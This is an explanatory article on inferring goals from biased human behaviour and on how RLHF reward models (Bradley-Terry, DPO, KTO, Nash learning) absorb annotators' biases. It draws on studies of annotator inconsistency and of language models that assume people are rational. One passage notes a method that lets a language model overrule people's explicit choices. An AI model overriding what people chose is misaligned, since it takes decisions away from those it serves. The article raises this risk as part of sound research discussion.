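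Many pairs give exactly the same behaviour. Take a commuter who drives every morning because they wrongly believe that the car is faster:

| What the commuter wants | How the commuter chooses |
|---|---|
| To save time | Misjudges the drive, then picks what seems best |
| To waste time | Misjudges the drive in the same way, then picks what seems worst |
| To drive | Always picks the best option |
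| To avoid driving | Always picks the worst option |
| Nothing | Drives regardless of any goal |

The second row changes the sign of the reward twice. If planner p fits the behaviour with reward R, then a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before applying p fits it with −R. An assistant that accepted this explanation would make the commute as long as possible. Any reward fits the behaviour if the planner ignores it, as in the last row. Whatever an assistant does, some reward that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

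Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits contains enough information to produce the behaviour, because one can simply apply the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
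2. A few extra instructions turn a description of the behaviour into one of the last three rows of the table. For example, the program can give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.
3. These three explanations are therefore always among the simplest.
4. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few instructions, so the second row is about as simple as the first.

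This holds even if the shortest description of the behaviour simulates the person's real goals and biases, because another program can run that simulation, keep only the actions and attach a different goal to them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is probably more complex than the false ones, because it must specify how large each mistake is. They offer this as a conjecture and support it with examples, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate or wine. The argument against simplicity holds without this conjecture, because it is enough that a goal and its opposite are equally simple. But it does assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

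### What could rule out the wrong goals?

Armstrong and Mindermann say that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, but they do not conclude that the task is hopeless. The Boltzmann model already makes one such assumption by requiring β to be positive, which excludes people who tend to choose worse options.

Shah and colleagues assume that people are close to optimal. This rules out the possibilities that the commuter wants to waste time or has no goal, but it favours the explanation that he always picks the best option and likes driving. It can help to watch him after a display in the hallway starts showing the true travel times, because he will then take the train if he wants to save time. But an unrestricted learner could still infer that he likes driving when there is no display but not when there is one. To rule this out, the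 learner also has to assume that people's goals don't depend on such details.

Tasks with known rewards provide firmer evidence. If experimenters pay the commuter for every minute saved and the commuter still drives, the learner can infer that the commuter misjudges travel times. This works only if the payment determines what the commuter wants during the test and the commuter makes the same mistake outside it.

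One could also ask people what they want. A smoker who says they want to quit gives the learner information that a count of cigarettes does not. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements about their own rationality vary. In a 1974 study of the Allais problem by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Other studies found that the order of questions affected how people described their values, and that people overlooked their own biases. Formally, an answer is also behaviour, so the learner must assume that people usually try to tell the truth about what they want.

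These objections show that self-reports are fallible, but they may still be useful. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves note that people often agree about other people's goals and mistakes, which means people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. A learner could adopt those assumptions too, although nobody has written them down in full.

Another source of evidence is how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds very strong cards in a poker game against Bob and decides to stay in. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She takes the same action either way, but her reasoning differs, because in the first case she judges from her cards that she is likely to win, and in the second she judges from Bob's manner that she is likely to lose. To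 detect this difference in a real person, one would first have to know which processes in the brain represent "cards" and "winning".

### When the bias itself changes

All these methods carry something over from the situations where the learner studied the person to other situations. Evans and colleagues carry over the formula for discounting, Lazzati and Metelli the utility curve, and *Supervised Reward Inference* the link between behaviour and reward. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they use rules of thumb suited to each. Evidence on risk attitudes supports this. Employees' insurance choices predicted almost nothing about how they invested their retirement savings, and some experiments found that earlier wins and losses changed how people gambled.

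A correction that works in one setting can make the inferred reward worse in another. Suppose a learner fits the 1992 version of prospect theory to the choices of people who read the odds of each gamble, then observes people who learn the odds by drawing samples. In the experiment by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, only 20% of those who sampled chose a 10% chance of 32 over a sure 3.

The gamble pays 3.2 on average, so a learner that assumes risk neutrality must attribute only slightly more than 0.2 of extra value to the sure option to explain why most people chose it. The learner with prospect theory gives the 10% chance a weight of 0.19 and treats the gamble as worth a sure 4.74, so it must attribute more than 1.74 of extra value to the sure option, over eight times as much. The people may have wanted only money, and many had probably seen the 32 rarely or never.

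Known-reward tasks would reveal this problem if they included gambles that people learn by sampling. The tasks used to fit a bias therefore need to resemble the situations where the learner will apply it in how people learn the odds, what they have recently won or lost, and how much is at stake. If those conditions vary in use, the learner has to model how the bias depends on them and needs known-reward tasks under each condition to check that model.

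## What does this mean for language models trained on human comparisons?

Developers of language models use the Boltzmann model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual steps. The language model first learns to imitate good answers. Annotators then see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers. Further training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers.

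### Bradley–Terry is the Boltzmann rule for two options

The reward model needs a formula that links scores to choices. Most developers use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the score. This is the Boltzmann rule for two options with β = 1, and it follows from the same Gumbel noise as McFadden's model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model, uses the same formula. Its score for an answer depends on how much training has raised the answer's probability.

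Setting β to 1 does no harm by itself, because a flexible reward model can learn rewards at any scale. Using the same β for every annotator and every prompt is a stronger assumption. It implies that, for the same gap in score, an expert and a tired beginner make errors at the same rate, and that errors are as common on questions about arithmetic as on questions about politics.

### A consistent bias becomes reward

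In a well-known experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about discrimination. Most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer an answer that makes this mistake to one that doesn't. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to their choices gives the wrong answer a score ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than the right one. Adding ten thousand annotators with the same bias would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

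The next stage of training can amplify the error. Developers usually maximise the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If τ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(score / τ).

Many papers call this strength β, but it is unrelated to the annotators' rationality. If the two answers were equally likely at first, the odds in favour of the wrong one become 3^(1/τ). With τ = 1, the model gives the wrong answer 75% of the time, as often as the annotators prefer it. This rises to 90% with τ = 0.5 and to over 99.99% with τ = 0.1.

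### How consistent are annotators?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations do not express a preference. They studied two datasets in which people used a 100-point scale to rate models' answers (PRISM) or the harmfulness of prompts (PluriHarms). They counted a pair of very similar items as inconsistent if the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. A check that included many more pairs from PRISM gave about 55%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs one counts.

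Some of the contradictions are extreme. One annotator rated the same reply to a greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 100 to one request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a second request that differed only in wording.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11.

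Noise could explain part of this pattern, though Ghafouri and colleagues consider it hard for a standard noise model to handle. Random answers on this scale average about 50, so if most prompts deserve a higher rating, people who often guess will seem more permissive. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild from serious prompts on one theme can therefore count as inconsistent.

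The harm ratings also differ from the data that reward models usually learn from. *PluriHarms* (2026) notes that its annotators were all based in the United States and rated English prompts rather than models' responses. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

Consistency checks also miss the errors that mislead a Boltzmann learner most. The commuter who drove on 170 of 200 mornings because of a false belief was quite consistent, and annotators who always get the Linda problem wrong would pass every such check.

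### Lowering β for suspicious comparisons

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, by Tiffany Horter and colleagues, keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but gives each comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the annotator's choice. The method then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In the larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. A comparison with D = 0.3 then gets a β of 0.95, while one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05, so the formula works almost like an on/off switch.

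The researchers used two collections of questions designed to trigger biases. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 on 29 biases. They turned each question into a choice between an unbiased answer and a biased one. They then simulated biased annotators, rather than asking people to compare the answers, by creating three labels favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the unbiased answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a small language model, Mistral 7B.

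| Share of unbiased answers | BRU | CogBias |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the same β for every comparison | 9–10% | about 1.7% |
| Trained with a β for each comparison | 49.2% | 67.6% |

Before this training, the model gave the unbiased answer to 42.4% of the CogBias questions. Training with a fixed β therefore turned a 3-to-1 majority for the biased answer into near-unanimity. β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1. The new method improved on the original model by 25 points on CogBias. Its 8-point improvement on BRU was not statistically significant, because the test had only 21 questions. Performance on an unrelated test of truthfulness hardly changed.

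### Why a lower β cannot reverse a bias

The table shows where the improvement comes from, using a hypothetical question on which three labels favour the biased answer and one favours the unbiased answer. The label for the unbiased answer keeps a β of 1, and the β of the other three varies.

| β of the three biased labels | Fitted score of the unbiased answer minus the biased one |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.10 |
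| 0.5 | −0.58 |
| 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.1 | +1.64 |

The unbiased answer gets the higher score only if the label favouring it has more than three times the β of each of the others. If all four labels have a β of 0.1, the fitted gap is −11, because lowering every β equally widens the gap without changing which answer scores higher. If all four labels favour the biased answer, any positive β still raises its score. Setting β to zero removes the misleading signal but adds no evidence for the unbiased answer.

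The model therefore has to learn the correct answer from the minority of labels that the method does not discount. An additional test on BRU supports this. In that test, β depended only on whether the question was likely to trigger a bias, so both kinds of label received the same β. The trained model gave the unbiased answer 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed β.

The method also depends on a judge that can already recognise the bias. On BRU, the judge identified the more biased answer 98% of the time. On CogBias, results improved by more than 80 points over a fixed β for the 21 biases that the judge recognised with over 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time. The comparisons with fixed and random values of β do not show whether the human labels add anything beyond the judge's choices, which developers could train on directly.

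For some biases in CogBias, the judge tended to misidentify which answer was biased. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples per bias to decide when to flip the judge's verdict. Only this step reverses a systematic error, and it needs examples with known answers. The researchers also warn of paternalism, since the method lets a language model overrule what people explicitly chose.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

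Some patterns of choice don't fit any set of scores. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. Under Bradley–Terry, each answer would have to score ln 2, or 0.69, more than the next. The three differences around the cycle would then add up to 2.08, but differences between fixed scores around a cycle always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

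Such a cycle can arise even when every annotator is rational. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

Disagreement affects the scores even without a cycle. Suppose 51% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 49% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But if annotators compare all pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks answers by their average share of wins, a rule known as the Borda count. That share is 51% for A and 74.5% for B, so B gets the highest score. This may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks B last. However, if developers had left out C, the same annotators' comparisons would have given A a higher score than B.

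A more detailed reward model does not solve the problem. Dong and colleagues show that such a model can distinguish more answers, which reduces one source of error, but must also fit more comparisons that may conflict. In their experiments, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, drops the single score. It models the probability that people prefer one answer to another, and looks for a policy whose answers no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-way cycle, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. (In practice, the method also penalises moving too far from the original model.)

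Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that this method still optimises an average. An answer that some people love and others hate can have the same average as one that everybody finds acceptable. They replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, and report better safety results without significantly reducing how often people prefer the answers.

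Neither method corrects a bias that annotators share. If 75% of annotators prefer the wrong answer to the Linda problem, that answer also beats the right one in the preference game.

### Prospect theory as a training objective

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built part of prospect theory into training. In their method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, each label marks a single answer as desirable or undesirable, so nobody has to compare two. The reward r of an answer is the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made it. The method compares r with a reference point z, an average over the answers the model might give, and assigns the value

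λ_D / (1 + exp(−β(r − z))) to a desirable answer, and λ_U / (1 + exp(β(r − z))) to an undesirable one.

Training maximises the average of these values. The two λs set how much each kind of label counts, and β sets how quickly the value levels off.

This is a loose version of prospect theory. The S-shaped curve replaces the original power function, which made the computation unstable. It omits probability weighting because people never see the probabilities of all the answers a model might give. Developers choose the λs, whereas the 2.25 in the 1992 theory was estimated from people's choices between gambles.

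KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In some tests it matched DPO while using up to 90% fewer desirable examples. But these results are weak evidence that annotators follow prospect theory, because Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that a simpler method, which gave preferred answers a reward of +1 and the others −1, did as well as DPO on all but the largest model. They conclude that no single objective is best everywhere.

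Later work has mostly valued KTO for its convenience. *MR-Align* (2025) uses it to make reasoning models more factual, because it works with single labels and tolerates unequal numbers of good and bad examples. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) also lists its simple labels as its main distinguishing property.

KTO assumes a value function and trains the language model to score well under it. It doesn't estimate what annotators would want without their biases. If a bias leads them to mark a wrong answer as desirable, KTO makes that answer more likely, as training with a Bradley–Terry model does.

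### Do language models expect people to be rational?

Language models' assumptions about people matter if the models are to judge which human choices are biased. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models to predict choices in the 9,831 gambling problems that Peterson and colleagues had used. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the option with the higher average payoff. People's choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48, and with GPT-4o's predictions at 0.61.

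Part of this gap comes from noise in human choices that the models didn't reproduce. When the models reasoned step by step, they gave one definite answer per problem, while people were often divided. The models therefore behaved as if β were close to infinite, and even a plain Boltzmann model would have improved their predictions of how people split. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models followed average payoffs less closely, but GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether.

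In another test, the models inferred a person's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human participants. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so a model that makes the same mistake can seem to understand human behaviour.

This assumption can make a player lose a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to, say, two-thirds of the average. Perfect reasoners would all pick 0. But if the average is 36, the target is 24, and a guess of 20 beats a guess of 0. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that language models often lost such games because they overestimated how logically people would play. The underlying study, *Strategizing with AI* (2025), also found that the models' own logic failed in the two-player version,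 where none played the strategy that is best whatever the opponent does.

Newer tests have found similar results. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which included Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best models won only 17% of their sessions of this game, though the win rate alone does not explain why they lost. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used models to simulate participants in business experiments. The models' biases went in the same direction as people's, but their decisions were closer to optimal than people's on average.

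Training on human feedback may contribute to the problem. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares models before and after such training. In one-shot games, the trained models' predictions were closer to the game-theoretic solution, which predicts people's choices in those games fairly well (correlation 0.62). The paper argues that the same tendency makes the models' predictions worse in longer interactions, where people react to what happened earlier.

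Studies differ on how closely language models' own choices resemble people's. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless told otherwise, but Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find that more advanced models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), 12 models chose between standard and premium products. Describing a purchase as a treat rather than a practical purchase, for example, made the models more likely to choose the premium product, as it does with people. However, only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed the changes in sensitivity to price and quality that explain this effect in people. A model that makes the same choices as people may therefore be a poor guide to why people make them.

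### The case for keeping Bradley–Terry

Bradley–Terry is easy to fit. If the score is a weighted sum of features, ordinary logistic regression finds the weights. The model also needs only comparisons, and Liu, Shi and Sun point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

The formula can also tolerate many errors. Skalse and Abate show that it identifies the better of two answers as long as a majority prefers that answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between answers that clearly differ in quality probably reflect stable preferences. They are more concerned about judgements that involve values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

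Developers can also extend the formula, for example by estimating a separate β for each annotator. Estimating a β for each comparison instead requires a judge that already recognises the bias. Nash learning can represent cyclic preferences but still treats biased choices as true preferences.

A developer who keeps Bradley–Terry can still check the data. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators some items twice, which would reveal noise. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. To find a consistent bias, developers could include questions with known answers, like the known-reward tasks that Shah and colleagues used to learn how simulated people plan. This is straightforward for the Linda problem, but much harder for questions about values, where people may disagree about which answer is right.
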